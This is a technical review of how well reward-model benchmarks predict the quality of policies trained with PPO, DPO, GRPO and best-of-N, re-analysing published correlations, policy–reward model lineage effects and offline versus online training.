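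Leaving out the weak reward models lowers the correlation for a purely statistical reason, known as range restriction. With a narrower range of benchmark scores, the same amount of noise in the outcome hides more of the relationship. If the relationship is a straight line with equal noise everywhere, the correlation in the restricted group is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation over the full range and $u$ is the standard deviation of the benchmark scores in the restricted group divided by that in the full group. The standard deviation is 19.2 for the twelve matched reward models and 5.9 for the nine good ones, so $u$ is 0.31, and a correlation of 0.88 should fall to about 0.51.

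The actual correlation is −0.26, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.49, so range restriction is unlikely to account for all of the drop. The relationship also flattens out within the good group. A straight line through the twelve points predicts a 5.5-point difference between the policies at the two ends of that group, which have benchmark scores of 49.8 and 68.5, but the one with the higher score is 0.4 points worse.

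The remaining differences may well be noise. Reward models 4 and 7 have the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, and presumably differ only in their random seed, yet the policies trained with them differ by 0.8 points. The policies for reward models 13 and 14, which also share all their settings, differ by 1.3 points. The policies for the nine good matched reward models span just 1.2 points, so the experiment can't show whether the benchmark ranks these reward models correctly, or even whether they differ in quality.

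The −0.72 comes from pooling different groups:

| Group | Average on RewardBench 2 | Average PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 good matched reward models | 60.6 | 60.1 |
| 2 trained only on Skywork data | 66.5 | 57.8 |
| 3 built on Llama Instruct | 71.4 | 55.6 |

The differences between these three averages account for 93% of the covariance behind the correlation. Higher scores went with worse policies because the mismatched reward models that Malik and colleagues used happened to have high scores. If they had used weak mismatched reward models instead, the correlation would have been positive. Across the same fourteen reward models, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.65 with the best-of-16 results, so the benchmark had not simply overrated the mismatched ones.

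Other benchmarks would not have helped. The same calculation gives these correlations with the PPO results:

| Benchmark | All 17 | 12 matched | 9 good matched | 14 without the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | 0.88 | −0.26 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.81 | 0.97 | −0.10 | −0.81 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | 0.97 | −0.32 | −0.72 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.78 | 0.96 | −0.44 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.12 | −0.29 |

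RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts with responses of varying style and length. Malik and colleagues also report that the five sets of scores correlate with each other at 0.89 or more across the seventeen reward models. The three bad reward models inflate these correlations too. For instance, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human preferences falls from 0.89 to 0.42 among the nine good matched reward models. Across all seventeen runs, RewardBench 2 has the lowest correlation of the five with PPO results, so these runs give no reason to prefer it to its predecessor for predicting those results. The abstract of Malik and colleagues' paper describes RewardBench 2 as "highly correlated with downstream performance", which is accurate for best-of-N but not for choosing a good reward model for PPO.

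### What counts as the same lineage

Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, and the paper's appendix places them in one lineage, so "lineage" in this advice must mean a shared branch of post-training. The match doesn't need to be exact, because two of the nine good reward models started from Tulu 8B RL, a later stage of the Tulu branch, and their policies scored 59.8 and 59.9.

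The best evidence for this comes from reward models that differ only in their base model or only in their data. Those below all used the same learning rate and one epoch of training:

| Preference data | PPO result, reward model built on Tulu 8B SFT | PPO result, reward model built on Llama 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 59.5 and 60.3 | 56.4 |
| Tulu + Skywork | 60.4 | 54.5 and 55.8 |
| Skywork | 58.5 | not tested |

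Changing the base model from Tulu to Llama Instruct lowered the score by 3.5 points with one dataset and about 5 with the other. Both drops are several times the difference between reward models with identical settings. Training only on Skywork data lowered the score by 1 to 2 points, which is harder to distinguish from noise. But the second Skywork-only reward model, trained for two epochs, did even worse.

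Malik and colleagues used only reward models with Tulu's tokenizer, because PPO is complicated to implement when the reward model and the policy divide text into tokens differently. This excluded all reward models built on Qwen or Gemma, so the seventeen runs provide no evidence on whether a reward model from another family would do even worse.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) shows one way the model family matters. Reward models built on Llama prefer words about agency, while those built on Gemma prefer words about communion, and the pretrained models already differ in the same way. Tulu and Llama Instruct have the same pretraining, so they should share any such bias, and it can't explain the gap between them.

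### Why the Llama-based reward models failed

Inaccurate scoring of the policy's responses seems an unlikely explanation, at least at the start of training. The same starting policy wrote the 16 candidates in best-of-N, and the Llama-based reward models selected better responses from them than any other reward model did. Two of the three were also trained on exactly the same data as the matched reward model in row 2, and the Tulu part of that data includes responses written by the starting policy. The problem probably arose as PPO changed the policy, or from the way PPO used the scores.

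One possible explanation is that reward models prefer familiar text. Malik and colleagues collected eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and ranked them with their own reward models. Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same was true of those built on Llama and Qwen. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it remained among reward models with the same training data.

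It is unclear how this preference would harm a PPO run. Every response in the run comes from the policy, so a fixed bonus for Tulu's writing would raise all the scores equally and leave the best policy unchanged. To affect the result, the preference would have to favour some of the policy's responses over others. A Llama-based reward model might, for example, reward responses that sound like Llama Instruct and pull the policy towards a style that doesn't improve its test results. A Tulu-based one would reward responses typical of Tulu, which would keep the policy near its starting point, much as a larger KL penalty does. Malik and colleagues tested neither idea. They present the preference mainly as a reason to include responses from many models in a benchmark.

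Language models that act as judges also vary in whether they favour their own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured twenty of them and found that eight did, nine were biased against it and three showed no clear bias. These results are a reason not to assume that a model always prefers its own kind of text, although the judges are not reward models with a scoring layer.

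The size of the scores might also explain the gap. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with the mismatched reward models at a lower β of 0.0325, and the gap remained. Lowering β this much has the same effect on the best achievable policy as multiplying the scores by 1.5. The change should therefore have helped if the Llama-based reward models' scores were slightly too small, but it doesn't rule out that they were too large, which would have required a higher β. Reward variance could also have differed between the groups, but the paper does not report it for these reward models.

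The damage could also have a more mundane cause, the value function, which many PPO implementations start as a copy of the reward model. If this implementation did so, changing the reward model's base also changed the value function's, and a value function built on Llama Instruct may have been worse at estimating rewards for Tulu's unfinished responses. The damage would then be specific to PPO, and GRPO would avoid it because it has no value function.

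### Mismatched reward models that worked

Other researchers have trained policies successfully with reward models from a different family. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran PPO on four policies with five public reward models as baselines for their own method. The table shows the change in each policy's average score over 20 tests.

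| Reward model | InternLM3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | +1.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B (built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B (built on Gemma 2) | +1.9 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback | +4.0 | +2.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |

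All four policies were instruction-tuned versions. Lineage did not seem to be the dominant factor. Skywork-Reward-8B produced no larger a gain with the Llama policy than with Qwen2.5-7B, although it and the Llama policy started from the same checkpoint, and the Gemma-based reward model beat it on all four policies. WorldPM came first and Skywork-Reward-27B second every time. The two InternLM reward models came closer to the others when they were used to train an InternLM policy, which suggests that sharing a model family adds perhaps a point.

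This contradicts the strongest reading of Malik and colleagues' result, that a mismatched reward model is useless, but it is compatible with the weaker reading that a mismatched reward model helps less than a matched one. Most of the gains in the table are between 0 and 3 points, about as large as the Llama-based reward models achieved with Tulu, and Dou and colleagues did not build a matched reward model for each policy for comparison. The closest they came was a conventional 7-billion-parameter reward model that they trained from InternLM2.5. It raised InternLM3-8B's score by 3.2 points, more than four of the five public reward models did, though its training data also differed from theirs.

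The Llama column can be roughly compared with Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment, which started from the same policy and included four of the same reward models. Of those four, InternLM2-Reward-7B trained by far the best policy with DPO, but with PPO it fell behind both Skywork reward models. PPO with either InternLM reward model also lowered the Llama policy's coding score from 71 to about 59. The prompts and the measure of quality also differed between the two experiments, so the change of algorithm may not explain the different ranking. Still, a developer who used the DPO ranking to choose a reward model for these PPO runs would have chosen badly.

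Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) provide a second counter-example in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 to train both Llama and Qwen policies with GRPO. The policies' post-training and the prompts both differed from the reward model's. In their ordinary RLHF runs, the average on three chat benchmarks rose from 7 to 32 for a policy starting from pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, and from 12 to 31 for one starting from pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. These policies had received only light training on example answers, so they had a lot of room to improve. Language models judged the chat results, while the tests in Malik and colleagues' experiment depend more on skills such as mathematics and coding. A mismatched reward model may be good enough to teach a chat style but not to improve those skills.

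Bhaskar and colleagues also swapped the reward model while keeping the Llama policy fixed. The newer Skywork-V2 raised the chat average to 33, but ArmoRM raised it only to 9. They conclude that stronger reward models train better policies, and Skywork-V2, the benchmark leader, did win here. It had done poorly in Shang and colleagues' experiments, but those used ArmoRM as the gold model, and ArmoRM's poor result here is a reason to be cautious about treating its scores as the truth. However, when the policy trained with Skywork-V2 also learned to reason before answering, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 61 to 48. This did not happen with the older Skywork reward model.

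Shang and colleagues' results do not fit a simple rule that the best reward model for a policy is one of the same lineage, either. GRM-Llama3.2-3B was the best of their thirteen reward models for both Llama 3.2 policies, but it was also the best for Qwen.

### Reusing the recipe

Malik and colleagues advise developers who use PPO to train a new reward model from their own policy's branch, using the data and methods of a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading that model. Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's authors, gave the same advice for RLHF in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, and added that for best-of-N sampling or data filtering, developers can pick the best reward model for their domain.

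The seventeen runs support the part of this advice about building a reasonable reward model from the right branch, but they show no added benefit from copying the best recipe on the leaderboard. Applying the recipe of reward models 13 and 14 to Tulu 8B SFT gives reward model 2 and raises the PPO result from about 55 to 60.4. But reward models with simpler recipes did equally well when they came from the Tulu branch. Adding Skywork data to the Tulu data raised benchmark scores by several points but had no measurable effect on the policy.

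Even that conclusion rests on one starting policy, one PPO implementation and three Llama-based reward models. The reverse experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the policy, is missing. If the match between policy and reward model explains the result, the Llama-based reward models should do better than the Tulu-based ones in that experiment. If the Tulu-based ones did better again, the cause would be something else about the Llama-based reward models.

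How success was measured also limits the result. Reporting each run's best checkpoint hides any later collapse, so the similar results of the nine good matched reward models do not show that they are equally safe to train against for longer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticises using general question sets as an indirect stand-in for the quality people want, and names Malik and colleagues' work as an example. A reward model might have improved the tone or helpfulness of the answers while barely raising scores on these nine tests.

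## Other benchmarks and metrics that report high correlations

Several research groups have proposed replacements for plain accuracy, and most report that their replacement predicts the quality of the trained policy well. Some replacements add pairs matched for style, while others add a measure of overoptimization, a check on the reasons behind the reward model's judgments, or an individual user's preferences.

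### Matching the style of the responses

Many reward models give high scores to long, neatly formatted answers, and RM-Bench tests for this. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it as having roughly 1,330 prompts, each with three chosen and three rejected responses. Each set of three has a concise response, a detailed one, and a detailed one with markdown formatting. Pairing every chosen response with every rejected one gives nine comparisons. In three of them the chosen response has the plainer style, so a reward model that always picks the more elaborate response gets those three wrong.

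*RM-Bench* (2024) reports a strong correlation between its scores and policy performance, and recommends the benchmark for choosing reward models. It also reports that even leading reward models struggle to beat random guessing when the style of the responses favours the wrong one. In the same year, Zhou and colleagues checked their benchmark, RMB, against downstream results. *Personalized RewardBench* criticises the checks in both papers, and Malik and colleagues' work, as indirect, and notes that such checks often use language-model judges with generic instructions.

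The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) compares reward models on RewardBench, RMB, PPE and other benchmarks, and finds that different models lead on RewardBench and RMB. It concludes that current benchmarks don't accurately predict the results of reinforcement learning.

### Measuring overoptimization directly

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, argue that benchmarks should not be designed around their correlation with downstream results, because those results depend on the optimisation method. They measure how far a reward model departs from the true reward as selection becomes stronger. Their main experiments use mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong.

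A policy writes 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the reward model picks the best from samples of increasing size. Kim and colleagues fit Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula to the results, which gives a curve $f$ for the true reward and a curve $g$ for the reward model. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves as a share of the area under $f$:

$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

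Here $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $k$ is the end of the measured range. If $g$ were 30% below $f$ throughout that range, γ would be 0.3.

Kim and colleagues tested 14 public reward models. γ explained more than 70% of the variance in PPO results when the policy was MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. But measuring γ takes over 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so they looked for a benchmark that predicts γ and needs fewer responses. They compared 16 benchmark designs on two policies, and the table shows the share of variance in γ (r²) that five of the designs explained.

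| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Scoring | Mistral policy | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human solution | One from GPT-4 before RLHF (as in RewardBench) | Accuracy | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o, three styles | GPT-4o, three styles (as in RM-Bench) | Average of nine comparisons | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.60 |
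| Three from random models | Three from random models | Average of nine comparisons | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | All chosen must beat all rejected | 0.94 | 0.84 |

RewardBench's design did badly partly because the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so length could reveal the answer. Rewriting one response in three styles helped less than collecting responses from several models. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, which introduced the RewardMATH benchmark, likewise recommends comparing one correct solution with many wrong ones. It reports that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with policy results, while RewardBench scores correlate weakly.

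The order of the 16 designs hardly changed between the two policies (Spearman's correlation is 0.97), although nearly all of them predicted γ less well for Llama. Changing the algorithm mattered more. For the same responses, the strict all-must-win score predicted best-of-N well, but the average of nine comparisons predicted PPO better. Kim and colleagues suggest that a stable learning signal is more important for PPO than a strict ranking.

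They also found that the benchmark designs that correlated best with γ weren't the ones that correlated best with PPO results. One design with an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ reached only 0.74 for PPO, while the best design for PPO exceeded 0.83. They see this as an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target, and warn that tuning a benchmark too closely to γ could make it valid only for particular reinforcement learning settings. The warning is sensible, but the gap is weak evidence for it. With only 14 reward models, the 95% intervals overlap heavily, at about 0.54 to 0.94 for an r² of 0.83 and 0.37 to 0.91 for 0.74.

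Kim and colleagues then used what they had learned in mathematics to build code and safety benchmarks, and compared nine reward models' scores with their best-of-16 results. Scores on the code benchmark correlated more strongly with the results than scores on RewardBench or RM-Bench did. The safety benchmark had a Spearman correlation above 0.6, but its r² was not significant. RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation with the safety results, so picking the reward model that scored highest on it would probably have made the policy's answers less safe.

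### Checking the reward model's reasons

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of two responses and then names the better one. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, argue that benchmarks should check the assessment as well as the verdict. In their example, a user's presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly picks the sympathetic reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

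Two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, motivated this work. Their accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. The policy trained with RRM-32B also earned steadily higher reward, but its test results collapsed.

The stricter score, called the fidelity score, takes three steps:

1. Gemini-3-Pro writes a reference explanation of why the preferred response is better. For HelpSteer3, a dataset with human comments, it combines the annotators' reasons.
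2. The reward model under test writes its own assessment and verdict.
3. Gemini-3-Pro picks out the deciding factors in the reference and checks whether the assessment names them.

An item counts only if the verdict is right and the reasons match:

$$\text{fidelity}=\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons})$$

On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B was 74.7% accurate, but 59.0% of its correct verdicts had unsound reasons, so its fidelity score was 0.747 × 0.410, or 30.6%. Qwen3-14B scored 44.5%. Gemini-3-Pro's judgments closely matched those of human annotators on 53 such decisions (F1 = 0.90).

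Lai and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen3-8B with each reward model and averaged the results over eight tests. The reward model compared each new answer with a fixed reference answer and gave +1 or −1, so the size of its scores could not affect the outcome. They trained four of the reward models themselves, rewarding the "verdict only" models for correct verdicts and the "R-Align" models only if their reasons also matched the reference.

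| Reward model | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Fidelity, HelpSteer3 | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Verdict only, 8B | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| R-Align, 8B | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Verdict only, 14B | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| R-Align, 14B | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 30.6% | about 54.8 |

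The last policy score is not published as a number, but 54.8 is the value that reproduces the published HelpSteer3 correlations. Across these seven policies, accuracy correlates with the policy's average at 0.366 (95% interval −0.53 to 0.88) and fidelity at 0.947 (0.68 to 0.99).

Much of the difference comes from RRM-32B:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
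|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still has the higher correlation on all three benchmarks when RRM-32B is excluded. The score is meant to catch reward models like RRM-32B, so this run belongs in the evidence. But this single failed run accounts for most of the difference between 0.366 and 0.947, and a developer using accuracy on HelpSteer3 or RewardBench 2 would have chosen the same best reward model, the 14B R-Align one.

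The two R-Align reward models also learned from almost the same criterion that the fidelity score measures, so the seven results are a less independent test of the score. Their success still suggests that training for sound reasons helps. Part of the score may reflect agreement with Gemini. On PPE, Gemini-3-Pro was less accurate than Qwen3-14B (62.7% against 65.2%) but had a higher fidelity score (61.6% against 41.1%). The method also cannot evaluate reward models that output only a number, as most of those in the earlier experiments do.

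### Predicting what one user wants

*Personalized RewardBench* has 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a rubric of what that user wanted to know. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the chosen answer to satisfy the rubric and the rejected answer to avoid it. Human annotators rated both kinds highly for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but the chosen answers averaged about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the rubric and the rejected ones about 1.5. Judging general quality should therefore do little to help a reward model pick the chosen answer, and no model tested scored above 75.9% in any of the three subject areas.

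The downstream check used six reward models and one small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with both best-of-16 and PPO with no KL penalty. A larger Qwen model graded the answers against the rubrics. Its preferences matched the human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, which is good support for using it as the judge. Two older sets of personal preferences were used for comparison.

| Benchmark | Spearman, best-of-16 | Spearman, PPO | NDCG, best-of-16 | NDCG, PPO |
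|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

NDCG measures how well two rankings agree and gives most of its weight to the top places. The paper emphasises it because developers mainly want to find the best reward model, and the benchmark identified the best one for both methods.

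That one correct pick accounts for the high NDCG. A random order of six reward models has an average NDCG of 0.70. If the right model is first and the other five are in random order, the average is 0.94, slightly more than the benchmark achieved. A random order would also reach a Spearman correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
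|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The reward model with by far the lowest accuracy produced the second-best policy, which was almost as good as the best. The same reward model had made two of Shang and colleagues' four policies much worse. Two of the PPO policies here scored below the starting policy's 0.136. The PPO policy trained with Skywork-V2-8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but only 0.02 on society questions. Some runs probably collapsed without a KL penalty. If so, a different β could have changed the ranking.

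The paper calls its rankings statistically robust because each accuracy figure comes from roughly a thousand pairs per subject. That sample size reduces the uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not from the small number of reward models or the variation between training runs. The policies also answered the benchmark's own questions and the judge used the same rubrics, which gave this benchmark an advantage over the two older ones.

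### What each check varied

| Study | Reward models | Varied besides the reward model | Held fixed | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Nothing | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO, prompts, β | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 | 113 | Nothing | Tulu 3 8B SFT, prompts | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO | 17 | Hyperparameters, keeping the best run | Tulu 3 8B SFT, prompts | 0.72 for all, −0.26 for the nine good matched ones |
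| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Algorithm, β, benchmark prompts | Starting policy, base model of the reward models | 0.75 for best-of-N, 0.64 for PPO |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 | Two policies, algorithm | Mathematics | r² above 0.83 for PPO with the best design |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Nothing | Qwen3-8B, PPO, prompts | 0.95 for fidelity on HelpSteer3 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | Algorithm | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, no KL penalty | 0.26 for best-of-16, 0.37 for PPO (Spearman) |
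| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Four policies, prompts, gold model, algorithm | KL coefficient in the main runs | Below 0.4 in the main runs (Spearman) |

Kim and colleagues came closest to testing a finished method on a new pipeline. They chose their design principles using mathematics tasks, then applied them to code and safety. They used only best-of-N in those two areas, so the result doesn't show that the design would predict the results of reinforcement learning there. Lai and colleagues tested the fidelity score on the same policy and training setup throughout. *Personalized RewardBench* compared two algorithms, but with one policy and the same six reward models.

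Shang and colleagues varied the most parts of the training setup. They used four policies, repeated their comparison on prompts from a second dataset, WildChat-IF, and with GRPO instead of RLOO, and report similar results. The improvement from harm-aware accuracy therefore has broader support than the other metrics' results, but the correlations were much lower than those from experiments with a single policy. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

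Other researchers later tested the older benchmarks on new pipelines and mostly found lower correlations than the original ones. The correlation between PPE's accuracy on human preferences and training results was about 0.7 with DPO, but 0.22 in Lai and colleagues' PPO runs. RewardBench 2's correlation in the same PPO runs was 0.38, about half its correlation across all seventeen of Malik and colleagues' runs. However, the PPO correlations are based on only seven policies, and their intervals include the original correlations. Shang and colleagues' mostly negative correlations for RewardBench 2 are stronger evidence that the original correlation doesn't hold on new pipelines, because they appeared with several policies, though not under every judge.

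## Experiments that change the algorithm, data and hyperparameters

Changing the algorithm, data or starting policy can greatly affect the trained policy. This makes a benchmark's ranking of reward models less accurate only if the effect differs between reward models.

### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a developer trains policies with two reward models, A and B, in two pipelines. The scores in this table are invented.

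| | Pipeline 1 | Pipeline 2, without interaction | Pipeline 2, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 60 | 65 | 62 |
| Reward model B | 58 | 63 | 66 |
| A's lead | 2 | 2 | −4 |

Pipeline 2 raises the average score from 59 to 64 in both cases. Without an interaction, both policies gain five points, which is a pure main effect, and a benchmark that correctly ranked A first for pipeline 1 is also correct for pipeline 2. With the interaction, A's policy gains two points and B's gains eight. A's lead falls by six points, which is the size of the interaction, and the benchmark ranks the worse reward model first for pipeline 2.

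Smaller interactions may not change the ranking. If A's lead shrank from 2 to 0.5, the ranking would still be correct, but the developer would gain very little by following it.

Most of the experiments below change one part of the pipeline and use a single reward model. They show how much that part matters, which helps in judging how much of the result is due to the reward model, but they can't tell us whether the part's effect depends on which reward model is used.

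### Changing four parts separately

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts. Most of their policies started from Tulu 2 13B, an earlier Ai2 model trained to imitate example answers. The scores are averages over tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

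| What changed | Effect on the policy's average score |
|---|---|
| Preference data, with DPO | From 51.5 to 61.0, a range of 9.5 points |
| PPO instead of DPO | +0.7 points on average |
| Reward model, with PPO | From 61.6 to 62.8, a range of 1.2 points |
| Mixed prompts, with PPO | −0.4 points for Tulu 2 13B, −6.9 for Llama 3 8B |

Ivison and colleagues conclude that data matter most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. Data clearly rank first, but the effect sizes aren't strictly comparable. The figure for the algorithm is an average difference between two options, while the figures for data and reward models are gaps between the best and worst of several options, which widen when researchers include a bad one.

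The effects of the data and the reward model also overlap. DPO trains the policy directly on preference data, but in PPO the data affect the policy only through the reward model. Improving the data also improves the reward model, so some of the 9.5 points could be attributed to either.

Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, similarly writes in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that switching between variants of the algorithm normally changes results less than switching between popular preference datasets.

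### Why better reward models helped so little

The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench varied by 18.8 points, from 61.0 to 79.8, while the trained policies' scores varied by only 1.2 points.

This is partly because the benefit was narrow. Ivison and colleagues found that larger reward models raised mathematics results by up to 5 points but hardly changed the other categories. A 5-point gain on one test out of ten raises the average by only half a point.

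Training prompts can further reduce the benefit of a better reward model. Being better at spotting wrong solutions only helps if the policy writes solutions during training, and most general chat prompts don't ask for any. Another limitation is that RewardBench measures accuracy on responses from other models. If two reward models mostly agree about the policy's own responses, PPO will train similar policies with them, whatever their benchmark scores.

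The differences are also close in size to the noise. The paper reports an average of 62.2 in one place and 61.7 in another for what appears to be the same set-up. That discrepancy is nearly as large as PPO's average advantage over DPO.

Malik and colleagues later found the same levelling-off among their nine good matched reward models. But the effect can be large. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with Skywork-V2 as the reward model, their lightly trained policy gained 24 points on chat tests.

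*Tulu 3* (2024) tested something close to the choice of reward model. Five language models labelled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, and the researchers used DPO to train a policy on each set of labels. The policies' average scores ranged from 56.6 with labels from Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with those from GPT-4o. All five labellers were capable, so they probably agreed about most pairs.

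The effect of data also shrank once the obviously poor datasets were gone. *Tulu 3* lists fourteen mixes of preference data for the 8-billion-parameter model, with average scores from 60.5 to 62.3. This 1.7-point range is much closer to the effect of the reward model than the 9.5 points Ivison and colleagues found for data.

The last row of the table above shows a real interaction between the prompts and the starting policy. The same change of prompts barely lowered Tulu 2 13B's score but lowered Llama 3 8B's by nearly seven points. This shows that a result from one starting policy can be badly wrong for another, although it doesn't by itself change the ranking of any reward models.

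### Offline and online training

Comparisons of DPO and PPO have produced conflicting results. Ivison and colleagues found a small advantage for PPO on Tulu 2. For Llama 3 8B, they report PPO ahead in their table but DPO ahead in the text.

In *Tulu 3*, PPO did slightly worse than DPO. The researchers trained a reward model once, on the preference data that DPO used, and ran PPO on the same prompts with several values of β. They didn't try to improve the reward model, so PPO might have done better with more work. PPO already took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with about 4 hours on one for DPO, or 14 times as much machine time.

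These comparisons change two things at once, because DPO uses a different loss from PPO and learns from responses collected before training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the two by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varying how often they updated the copy of the model that writes the responses. Offline DPO never updates this copy, semi-online DPO updates it every few steps, and online DPO updates it at every step.

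For chat, every run used Athene-RM-8B, one of the reward models in Frick and colleagues' experiment. For mathematics, a program checked the answers instead.

| Training method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
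| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are chat tests in which a language model compares the tested model's answers with those of a reference model. Online DPO scored higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval but lower on Arena-Hard, and the two were about equal in mathematics. Both scored far higher than offline DPO. Generating new responses during training therefore seems to matter more than the choice between DPO and GRPO.

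This is a little surprising for chat, because the two methods use different information from the reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues built each DPO pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, so only the order of the scores affected training. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, so the size of the gaps between scores also had an effect. This made no consistent difference with Athene-RM-8B, but it might with a reward model whose gaps are less reliable.

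Frick and colleagues used offline DPO with the same starting policy, which allows a rough comparison. Their best policy scored 44 Arena points above their worst, which multiplies the odds of winning a comparison by 1.3. Switching from offline to online DPO with one reward model multiplied the odds by about 4.3 on AlpacaEval and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. The judges and opponents differ across these evaluations, and language-model judges may share Athene's preferences. Even so, how the reward model was used in training probably affected the result at least as much as which of the nine popular reward models was chosen.

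Other work also finds online training stronger, with some qualifications. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) found DPO considerably better than imitation, and GRPO better still, on a small arithmetic task with the same Llama model. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) studies offline training of coding models, where a policy can collapse. It also notes that supposedly online runs are partly off-policy, because developers generate responses with separate, faster software that doesn't exactly reproduce the model being trained.

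*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) objects to experiments that start from a finished chat model. The developers of such a model have already balanced many skills, and further training on a narrow set of chat prompts can raise AlpacaEval scores while damaging skills that nobody measures. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat gains are open to this objection, so their large jump on AlpacaEval may overstate the overall improvement.

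Offline DPO takes less compute and is easier to control. A developer can inspect the pairs before training, reuse them in many runs, and rely on the reward model only for responses it has already scored. Online training is better at finding responses that the starting policy rarely writes, and it can correct mistakes that appear during training, but it requires the reward model to score text that nobody has checked. Semi-online DPO is more efficient than fully online training because many machines can generate responses independently between updates.

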